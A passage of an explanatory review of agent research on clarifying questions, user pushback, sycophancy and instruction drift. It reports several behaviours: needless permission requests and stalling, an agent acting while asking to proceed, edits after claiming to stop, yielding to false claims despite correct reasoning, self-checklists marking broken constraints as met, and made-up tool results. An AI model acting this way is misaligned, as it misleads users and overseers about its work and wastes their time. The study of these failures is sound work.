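value(*t*) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

where C(*t*) is the share of actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information. If 40% of the actions so far rested on a guess, an answer now keeps at most 60% of the value it would have had at the start.

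The clearest results came from short tasks on a benchmark called MCP-Atlas. When the goal was unclear and agents never learned it, they succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 40% of tasks. Learning the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% for complete instructions. Learning it at 30% raised success to only 50%, and learning it at 70% didn't help. Supplying a missing data source made less difference, and it also helped less when it came later. Success rose from 33% to 46% when agents got the source early, but only to 36% when they got it halfway through.

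Gulati and colleagues' coding results contradict another of their conclusions, that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software issues, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The claim that no model asks at the best moment is also doubtful. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Both times are late for a question about goals but tolerable for one about data sources. These averages also come from office tasks where the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

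Asking every question at the start isn't enough, because many gaps in a task appear only once the agent has begun exploring. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A sensible agent would therefore confirm the goal first and ask about other gaps as it finds them.

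### Missing details in coding tasks

HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or conflicting requirements. A simulated colleague answers any question about one of the gaps and calls every other question irrelevant. The table shows how well four models' questions targeted the gaps.

| Model | Database: gaps asked about | Database: questions that hit a gap | Coding: gaps asked about | Coding: questions that hit a gap |
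|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The two GPT models missed roughly three-quarters or more of the gaps, and nearly half of the questions they asked were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did reasonably well on database tasks, but on coding tasks it missed two-thirds of the gaps and about three in four of its questions were irrelevant. With complete information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, those rates fell to 5–39% for database tasks and 1–9% for coding tasks.

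Trinh and colleagues removed tasks that models could solve by guessing, so an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. They also counted reasonable questions about anything outside the planned gaps as irrelevant. The scores are a fair test of finding hidden gaps, but they probably exaggerate how often agents fail at everyday work because they didn't ask a question.

Asking questions can help an agent considerably when a client leaves out most of the important details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software projects from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client only before it began coding. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of projects with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%,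 39% and 71%.

The difference between 49% and 75% shows how much GPT-5.6 Luna failed to learn or understand from the conversation. Most users should expect a few questions to help far less than the increase from 6% to 49% suggests. The software had to pass tests that depended on details such as how to start the program and what its output should look like, and the initial request left some of these out. Li and colleagues also told the agents to clarify such details, so the experiment shows what questions can achieve but provides little evidence of whether agents would ask them unprompted.

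The gain was modest on smaller programming problems. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 419 problems with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. When told either to ask a question or to write the code, GPT-5.5 asked few questions. About 59% of them matched a known gap in the requirements, but they covered only 15% of the gaps.

The researchers then used a method that comes close to measuring L directly. For each candidate question, the model wrote two plausible answers and generated three programs for each. The researchers ran all six programs on the same inputs and kept the question only if, on at least one input, the two answers produced different results and at least two of the three programs for each answer agreed. If both answers seem to lead to the same behaviour, the user has little reason to care which is right.

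With this method and checks for relevance, GPT-5.5's questions covered 37% of the gaps, and half of the questions matched a gap. But the share of problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Evidently, either many of the extra answers didn't affect whether the final program passed, or the model failed to use them properly.

Fang and colleagues also found direct evidence of redundant questions. One of their checks discards any question that the requirements already answer. When they removed this check, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that matched a gap fell from 36% to 26%. Without it, the model would have asked users for more information they had already supplied.

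### Why a coding agent pauses in real use

These experiments use tasks with gaps that researchers planted or selected. The best data on pauses in ordinary work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it could tell, to some extent, when it needed help. Anthropic warns, however, that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

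Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why the agent stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Claude Code thus stopped to offer a choice nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a request. This is the best available evidence of how often agents offer options, but it doesn't show how many of the choices were worth the user's time. Some users probably wanted them. Claude Code has a planning mode, which Anthropic says may affect how often it pauses. Requests for credentials are easier to justify, since an agent has no good way to guess a password, but it could probably have found some of the diagnostic information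 itself.

Users' reasons for interrupting the agent suggest that it failed to ask some useful questions. In a separate sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections. A timely question would have prevented some of these, but not the corrections of plain coding errors. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Anthropic's data also suggest that an agent that asked permission only before irreversible actions would rarely have to ask. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The calls came from many products, so we can't tell from this figure how many of Claude Code's own permission requests were needless.

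Users seem to reach a similar view with practice. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving each step in advance with stepping in when something looked wrong.

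### Permission for work already requested

Newer models still stop to ask for approval when developers would prefer them to continue. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, on complex unattended jobs, sometimes asks permission for a step that the original request already covered. Here p is close to 1, so asking gains almost nothing. Anthropic notes that this behavior suits pair programming, where a user is there to approve the step. In an overnight job, the same question can delay the work by hours.

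OpenAI describes a milder tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra. When the user's intent is unclear, the model may suggest a step and wait for the user's agreement. Waiting is sometimes right, because the uncertainty is real. It is harder to justify when the step is easy to reverse, since the agent could take it, state its assumption and let the user object. OpenAI therefore advises developers to let the model make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

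OpenAI and Anthropic give very similar guidance on when a model should ask the user a question. OpenAI's suggested instructions reserve questions for significant changes of scope, real obstacles, decisions that belong to the user, and irreversible or destructive actions. Anthropic's tell the model to check in when different readings of a request "would lead to materially different work" (in effect, when L is large), and to first finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Neither company reports how often its model stops to ask.

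A permission request protects the user only if the agent waits for the reply. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity code editor reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. The model's visible reasoning included the words "Awaiting User Confirmation".

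The reply contained a valid tool call, so the harness ran the call despite the question. When the user complained, the agent replied that it had combined its explanation and its action. That matches the record, but a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. This is also one user's report, so it shows only that the failure is possible. A harness that holds edits for approval would prevent it.

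### Too many, too few or badly placed

The strongest evidence that agents ask too much comes from customer service and shopping. Without a limit, the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, not counting the confirmations that company policy required. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Many of the questions therefore added little to the score. The limits did lower it, though, and a user with an expensive problem might gladly answer another question for a better chance of success.

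To help agents choose better questions, Zhang and colleagues had them check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the results of their own tool calls. At the same limits, this reduced the burden by another 13% and the average task score by less than one point. The number of questions a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from them. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of users' attention as any of the other six models.

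Extra questions can also harm the agent's work. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with missing details, finds that extra questions add irrelevant or unusable information to the agent's context, which offsets anything useful the agent learns from them.

In the coding studies, by contrast, agents asked too few questions and left most of the gaps untouched, though the same systems also asked needless ones. Fang and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two popular harnesses. In OpenHands, it asked at least one question on 32.5% of the problems that needed none, yet missed about 92% of the gaps in the others. In Claude Code, it asked on only 5% of the complete problems but missed about 94% of the gaps. The choice of harness had a large effect on needless questions but very little on useful ones.

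The evidence best supports the view that agents ask questions at the wrong points. They also ask too few when a request has serious gaps. There is less support for the claim that agents generally ask too many, because the reports of needless permission requests don't include rates and the customer-service results may not apply to coding. A developer who simply tells an agent to ask less may reduce pointless interruptions but also lose some of the few useful questions.

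## What agents do when a user pushes back

An agent that stops at the wrong moment usually gets another message from the user, often a less patient one. How it should respond depends on what the user is pressing for. In the leap-year exchange, the user has already asked three times for a fix and wants the agent to act sooner. Another user might press the agent to change a correct answer by insisting that 1900 was a leap year and that the test is therefore wrong. A third might press it to break a developer's rule by demanding that it publish the fix at once, without the required review. The agent should act on the request for a fix if the work is authorised, but it shouldn't falsify the test or skip the review.

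A user who doubts the test may have a good reason, and the agent should check. The objection becomes pressure when the user repeats it without new evidence. The table shows six ways the agent could respond next in the exchange. In the last two rows, the user also insists that 1900 was a leap year.

| Response | What the agent does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It corrects the date function, runs the tests and reports that they pass. | The user has the fix. |
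| Apologise and promise again | It writes "Sorry for the delay, I'll fix this right away" and issues no tool call. | Nothing has changed. |
| Repeat the question | It asks which test is failing. | The user has to name the test again. |
| Offer a menu | It asks whether to patch the function, write a helper or replace the date library. | The user has a third option to consider and still no fix. |
| Give in | It rewrites the test so that 1900 counts as a leap year. | The tests pass and the program is wrong. |
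| Hold a justified refusal | It explains why 1900 was not a leap year, leaves the test alone and corrects the function. | The user has the fix and may still be annoyed. |

### Repeated requests to refactor

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied pressure to keep acting after the useful work was done. They repeatedly asked coding agents to refactor code, or tidy it without changing what it does. The first test suite contained 50 short Java algorithm programs that were already clean. The second contained ten highly graded student projects of roughly 16 to 34 files each.

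The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. A language model played the user and asked for more refactoring ten times in a row. It could not tell the agent what to change, where, how or why, so the repeated requests added no information. Repeating this for each of the five models on 60 codebases gave 3,000 turns.

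Standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and then levelled off, so Jiang and colleagues expected a good agent to make at most one round of edits and then decline to make more. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, or 15%. On the algorithm programs, Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns on average and Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the GPT models mostly kept editing until the end or close to it.

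The researchers measured the size of each turn's edits as

churn(*t*) = lines added, deleted or modified in turn *t* / lines in the original code

Two of the six signals of over-compliance use this measure. The table gives the results for the algorithm programs, where a "stop" is the first turn with no edits.

| Signal | What it measures | Lowest and highest model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Churn before the stop | Total churn up to the first stop | 8.2 times the original code (Sonnet 4.6) to 31 times (GPT-5.4) |
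| Churn after the stop | Total churn in all later turns | None for GPT-5.4, which never stopped, to 6.7 times (Opus 4.8) |
| Edits despite a claim to stop | Share of turns with such a claim in which the agent still edited | 4% (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) to 36% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Rollback | Classes, methods and similar elements that the agent added and later deleted | 1.5 per program (GPT-5.5) to 13 (GPT-5.4) |
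| Reimplementation | Elements that disappeared and later returned | 0.02 per program (both Claude models) to 1.3 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Recurrence | Share of a turn's changes that fell on elements the agent had changed before | 4% (Opus 4.8) to about 25% (the GPT models) |

On the student projects, churn before the stop was only 0.5 to 0.9 times the original code, partly because the projects were much larger.

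Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs but edited the most after stopping. This is partly because a model that first stops at turn three has seven turns left in which to resume. Over the whole run, Opus 4.8's changes added up to about 16 times the original code, compared with about 10 times for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 and 31 times for GPT-5.4. Still, Opus 4.8 often resumed editing when the user asked again without adding anything new.

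On the student projects, Opus 4.8 made edits in 72% of the turns in which it said it was stopping. This figure is probably too high, because a keyword detector identified the claims to stop, and it could flag a message such as "I extracted one method and no further changes are needed," which is consistent with having made an edit. The researchers tested the detector by checking whether the turns it flagged had no edits. It found 430 of the 454 no-edit turns with a precision of 0.72, so it flagged about 600 turns, of which about 170 contained edits. Those 170 turns were counted as false alarms when the researchers tested the detector, and as contradictions when they measured the agents' behavior.

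When agents left the code alone, they explicitly declined in 83% of cases, said that the code was already good in 47%, and asked for a concrete goal in 61%. These responses could overlap. Asking for a goal is sensible because only the user knows what the refactoring is for.

These agents did too much rather than too little mainly because of the task. The request to refactor was vague, so they could always satisfy it by changing something, and they had the tools and permission to do so. The request also had no criterion for when the work was finished. In the leap-year exchange, by contrast, the user wanted one specific result that the agent hadn't delivered.

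A turn that ended with only a promise to act would have counted as a stop in this experiment. Only 24 of the 454 no-edit turns matched none of the three kinds of reply, so such promises probably made up under 1% of all turns. Repeated demands for action evidently don't make an agent stall when it always has an easy edit to make.

It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong. The user asked for refactoring and had the authority to ask for it, so editing the code was compliance, not drift. Jiang and colleagues call it over-compliance because the edits had to be reviewed but didn't improve the code. They describe their user as a worst case, and they did not check whether the programs still worked after the edits.

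The pattern persisted both at higher reasoning effort and in large open-source projects. It also persisted when a simulated expert gave concrete directions, but this is weaker evidence because users normally want an agent to follow concrete directions.

### Impatient customers

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) pressured agents to act sooner while they still had work to do. Five models attempted 89 travel and restaurant booking tasks and 157 airline and retail tasks, with four attempts per task. The simulated user was either cooperative or impatient. An impatient user could become angry when the agent reported a failure, or when it still hadn't finished after the user had supplied everything it needed. Once angry, the user stayed hostile.

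Success on the booking tasks fell from 63% to 48% for Llama-3.1-70b and from 78% to 69% for Qwen3-235b. GPT-4.1-mini barely changed, going from 93% to 91%. GPT-4.1-nano did slightly better with impatient users on the booking tasks but worse on the airline and retail tasks. These models are old, so the changes in their success rates matter more than the rates themselves.

All five models apologised far more often to impatient users. Each conversation was limited to 30 steps, and Shim and colleagues argue that apologies used up steps, delayed the task and provoked more anger. The models that apologised most were also the ones whose performance fell the most, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not test it directly, for example by giving the agents more steps or forbidding apologies. They also did not count unkept promises, so the result does not show whether agents under pressure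 keep making promises they fail to keep.

In the airline and retail tasks, agents could transfer the customer to a human. The researchers observed that agents facing difficult users did this excessively, so they removed eight scenarios in which a transfer was the right outcome. An agent that transfers a customer it could have helped has stopped early. However, the observation covers all the difficult behaviours in the study, including rambling and half-finished messages, and the researchers give no rate.

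Some users also requested things that the tools could not do, such as a window seat when the booking tool had no seat option. The agent should decline that part and complete the rest. Success fell for every model in both sets of tasks. Qwen3-235b made up tool results more often, and other models kept reloading documentation they had already read. The experiment shows that agents can handle a request badly even when refusing it is clearly correct, although these users weren't pressing the agent to break a rule.

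A difficult user can also lead an agent to ask for help it doesn't need. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists failures that appeared when researchers varied the simulated user's manner. In one, the agent wrongly treats a tool as unavailable, then abandons that part of the task or asks the user for clarification. In another, it accepts the user's vague description of a device instead of running an available check.

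Real customers may behave differently from a language model playing an angry one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests. However, human judges mostly found Shim and colleagues' simulated impatient users more realistic than those produced by a simpler method.

### Insisting on a wrong answer

Researchers can test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by pressing the model to change a correct answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and won't be persuaded. This user answered each of the target model's replies with a new objection, for up to 25 turns. The conversation ended early if the target collapsed, meaning that it asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

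Half of the 200 conversations were about factual errors, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The other half began with requests for advice that took a stereotype for granted. The table shows how many conversations had ended in collapse by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | Factual error, turn 5 | Factual error, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
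| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual figures include cases in which the model never gave the correct answer in the first place, from 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, including its own. A human checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 88.

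A short test misses many collapses. But these rates could only stay level or rise with more turns, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. Of the 58 factual conversations in which Sonnet 5 had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, 20 collapsed in the next five turns. Of the 30 that lasted beyond turn 15, only two did. The conversations that lasted longest were probably about facts the model was more confident about, so later pressure had less effect.

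*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that models gave way less often under repeated pressure. Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave way in its reasoning in 37% of tests with one message pressuring it, but in only 11% of tests with several. For Mistral-Small-4, the rates were 61% and 57%. The two studies score yielding differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but more pressure does not always produce more sycophancy.

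Models can give in to a user even when they know the right answer. Tang, Wei and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models at the point where the models gave in, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreeing a lie in its reasoning and planned to add a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. The researchers conclude that the model chooses to please the user. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its reply, so this is stronger evidence that the models were not simply ignorant than that they had any particular motive.

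The model weakened its position after 44% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 22% of the turns in which it plainly disagreed. The simulated user chose its approach during the conversation, so part of the difference may come from when it used emotional appeals.

None of this involved tools. An agent under the same pressure could run a test or look up the rule, which might help it resist. But yielding could also do more damage, because the agent would change files as well as its answer. Since the user in *SPINE* is always wrong, a model that never changed its mind would score perfectly, even though it would also reject valid corrections in real work.

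### Pressure to break a developer's rule

None of these experiments has a user repeatedly press an agent to break a rule that its developer set. The closest evidence comes from Kruthof's writing study, in which adherence fell slightly under pressure, but that study involved no tools.

Every commercial model in *SPINE* resisted user pressure better in the stereotype conversations than in those about factual errors. Tang, Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them to defend facts against a stubborn user. If that is right, a rule that the developer has trained into the model should withstand pressure better than one that appears only in a system prompt. They did not test this, and the two sets of conversations differed in other ways.

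### Corrections in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The paper sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something failed.

Much of this pushback gives the agent new information, so it isn't user pressure in the sense used here. For example, a user who complains that "the build now fails on line 40" is also reporting where the problem is. A high rate of pushback therefore mostly shows that users often steer agents, not that agents spend half their time under pressure that adds no new information.

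Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined users' objections in 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a user's objection revealed a problem, and human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample. Most often, in 38% of episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them to stop, even after repeated complaints, though the researchers don't say how often this happened.

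The study's best-known figure is that 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the user pushed back. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, cites it in warning that human oversight assumes an agent will change course when someone corrects it. The figure is a poor measure of whether agents do so, because it covers only the 9% of episodes with a resolution in the log and includes cases in which the agent fixed the problem after the user objected. In the other 91% of episodes, the conversation does not show what happened.

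The figure is also weak evidence of whether agents can correct themselves, because the data include only episodes in which the user objected. Episodes in which the agent noticed its mistake before the user did would usually be missing.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested the effect of corrections in a controlled experiment. It saved 129 tasks at the point where an agent had just made a mistake, then had other models continue from there. The models received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the mistake, or a plan for repairing it. In the telecom and banking tasks, twelve models corrected the mistake in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 with a notice, 14 with the location and 54 with a plan. Many of the mistakes may have been impossible to fix, so the low totals matter less than the increase when models received a plan.

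Some models acknowledged the mistake without repairing it. On telecom errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of runs with a repair plan but corrected none. Qwen3-4B told the user in 67% and corrected 17%. An apology or an admission is therefore weak evidence that the agent is about to fix the mistake.

GPT-6.1-sol did much better. When it had the location of the mistake, it completed 11 recoveries in these telecom and banking tasks, and in nine of them it made the fix before telling the user. With the repair plan, which required asking before correcting, it completed 13, all after asking. Asking first was reasonable because the mistakes affected the user's own account, but successful recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with the plan, up from 11 without it.

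The notices in Dokme and colleagues' experiment came from the harness and had a neutral tone, so the experiment tested how agents respond to information rather than to a user's annoyance. The results still suggest that telling an agent "this is wrong" will achieve less than explaining what to undo and how.

### Which comes first

Users do press agents that have already stalled or failed, but questions from the agent can't explain most of the pushback in *SWE-chat*. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, so even if every question had provoked pushback, questions would account for at most about 7% of it. Baumann and colleagues did not count announced actions separately, so the share of pushback they provoked is unknown.

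No study described here isolates the reverse effect, in which pressure makes an agent announce actions, repeat questions or offer menus. Shim and colleagues came closest by running the same tasks with cooperative and impatient users. Their results suggest that impatience can prolong a delay, at least in older models. But their users became angry only after a failure or delay, and the main outcomes were apologies and completed tasks. Jiang and colleagues had no comparison in which the user stopped asking, and their agents mostly responded by editing.

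Ordinary logs can suggest that pressure causes stalling even when it has no effect. Suppose, in an invented set of 1,000 turns, that 800 belong to easy tasks and 200 to hard ones. The agent stops early in 10% of the easy turns and 40% of the hard ones, whatever the user's tone. Users complain before 5% of the easy turns and half of the hard ones:

after a complaint: (40 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.40) / 140 ≈ 31% stop early

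without a complaint: (760 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.40) / 860 ≈ 13% stop early

Complaints appear to more than double the rate of early stopping, but only because users complain more about hard tasks.

To separate the two, a researcher would need to hold everything constant except the pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method for chat models that replays the same conversation with and without one line of pressure. Dokme and colleagues show how to restore an agent's files and history to the same point for each run. A researcher could combine these methods by saving a session just after an agent has stalled, sending either "continue" or "continue" with an angry complaint, and comparing how often the agent then acts, promises, asks or offers options. A second pair of runs, starting from a session that is going well, would show whether pressure can cause a stall or only prolong one.

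Testing the opposite question, whether stalling provokes pushback, requires a user who can react to changes in the agent's behavior. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 real coding sessions and replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and the other told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of the comparisons on a score that combines goals met with the number of messages the user had to send. Kim and colleagues were testing their simulator rather than the cause of pushback, and their instructions covered every kind of objectionable action. The same method could test whether stalling provokes pushback if the two agents differed only in whether they ended turns on a promise or an unnecessary question.

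## How instructions lose their hold in long conversations

An agent can stop following an instruction even when nobody pressures it to. Suppose the agent in the leap-year exchange is also told to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first hour and then begins to skip them. The instruction may still be in the model's input but have less influence because there is so much other text around it. The agent may have skipped the tests once and then copied its own example. The instruction may conflict with values the model acquired in training. Or the harness may have replaced the early conversation with a summary that left the instruction out.

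*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability* (Li et al., 2024) reported early evidence of drift in chat models that newer ones have long since replaced. Later experiments help distinguish these explanations, though each covers only a few models and a narrow kind of task.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

The simplest explanation for drift is that the model has forgotten the instruction. Kruthof tested this in the experiment with research proposals. After each of the first five turns, a program copied the conversation and prompted the model to restate the brief's objective, hard constraints and banned moves. The answer stayed out of the real conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder. A judge model separately scored the final proposal from 0 to 4 for adherence to the constraints.

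A run counted as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and the adherence score was below 4. Kruthof published 2,146 runs and analysed 2,116, excluding 30 from an abandoned pilot. The restatements were 97% accurate on average. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did noticeably worse, because a length limit cut off its answers. It scored 100% once Kruthof raised the limit. The table covers the runs in which the user kept pressing for improvements.

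| Model | Knows but violates, Claude Opus 4.6 judging | Knows but violates, GPT-5.4 judging | Change in adherence from a single proposal, Opus judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 42% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 68% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 80% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 96% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 99% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% | 96% | −0.37 |
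| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 96% | −0.70 |

The judges disagree too much for either set of percentages to count as the true rate. They agree much more on how far each model's adherence fell under pressure, so the last column is better evidence of drift. GPT-5.4's adherence barely fell, so most of its violations were not drift. It would have made about as many in a single proposal.

Most of the lapses were mild. Opus gave 91% of the "knows but violates" runs a 3, the score for stretching a constraint. Human raters were stricter, finding at least one outright violation in 7.7% of the single proposals they read and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

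The models didn't catch the drift when they checked their own work. The final message had to include a checklist of constraints, and for 229 of the entries, the judge considered the constraint stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none. A developer therefore learns little about whether an agent followed its instructions by asking it to repeat them or confirm that it followed them.

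Kruthof's result rules out forgetting, but only for short conversations. The brief was always in the model's input, and the longest conversation filled about 6% of the context window. Some models may also have given the latest request priority over the brief, which is a choice between instructions rather than forgetting. In a small follow-up pilot with coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite broke a constraint in 19 of 20 attempts before any pressure began, so the pilot gives no evidence of drift in code.

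### Competition from accumulated text

A rule can remain available and still have less influence as the conversation grows. When a model generates a token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified case, one token carries the instruction and has a relevance score of s, while n other tokens each score 0. The weight on the instruction is

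weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 7, the instruction gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens and about 1% among 100,000. A real model can learn during training to score instructions highly enough to offset this dilution.

*Slipstream* (2026), a study of how agents manage long histories, cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grow, even when they still contain all the relevant information. On rule-following, *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage, who found that models break "don't do X" rules more often as a conversation gets longer and attributes this to diluted attention.

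McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the idea by putting a deliberately trivial rule in Claude Code's configuration file. The agent had to begin every new or modified function with a comment reading "@tracked". A program checked about 16,000 functions from 1,650 sessions. The agent never wrote the comment without the rule, so every appearance was due to the instruction.

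McMillan found no detectable difference in how well agents followed a rule in a 25-line configuration file and in a 500-line one, and the statistics favoured no effect. Moving the rule within the file or adding a second file that contradicted it made no detectable difference either. The file-length result is evidence against the idea that any surrounding text weakens a rule. But 500 lines is tiny compared with the history of a long session, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens after hours of tool results.

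Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If an agent complied 95% of the time on its first function, the odds would be 0.95/0.05 = 19. Fifteen functions later they would be

19 × 0.944^15 ≈ 8.0

which corresponds to about 89%. The real decline was less regular than this, with much of it in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, and it appeared in two of the three tasks long enough to show it. The choice of task mattered more, with a gap of 26 percentage points between two of them.

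The decline may also occur because the agent copies its own earlier omissions. Once it has left the comment off one function, it has an example without the comment when it writes the next. McMillan's experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the amount of text.

### Imitation of earlier behaviour

Menon and colleagues separated the two by changing whose behaviour the history contained. In their trading simulation, agents were told to maximise profit. They first received emails and news urging them to invest for the environment. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the profit goal with only minor fluctuations.

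The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten steps, as if the earlier steps were their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same emails, followed the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. A model can therefore resist pressure in a test and still drift when it continues a weaker agent's work.

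In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and the first ten after the switch, and then the other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of 0 within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. The system prompt explicitly covered existing holdings, so Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It looks at least as much like a failure to undo another model's investments, because the models' own new decisions were correct.

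A model's own past actions can have a similar effect. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons first mostly did too. Every earlier step in this test had followed the instruction in force at the time. However, the researchers did not announce the change in a message, so the models that failed to switch may not have noticed it.

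It is unclear how far this generalises. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to sort patients by insurance status, most of the same models recovered fully after inheriting GPT-4o-mini's work. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio. They also ran only five simulations per emergency room experiment, compared with ten per trading experiment.

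Kruthof mentions a related result from Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which models make a mistake and fail to recover. An early mistake stays in the conversation history, where it can affect what follows.

If agents imitate their own earlier behaviour, one unkept promise might lead to another. Imitation could also make an agent that has repeatedly asked for permission, perhaps for good reasons at first, start asking about steps that need no approval. Neither Menon and colleagues nor McMillan tested these possibilities. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' refactoring experiment often resumed editing after they had stopped, which suggests that past behaviour has a limited influence on what an agent does next.

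### Conflict with trained values

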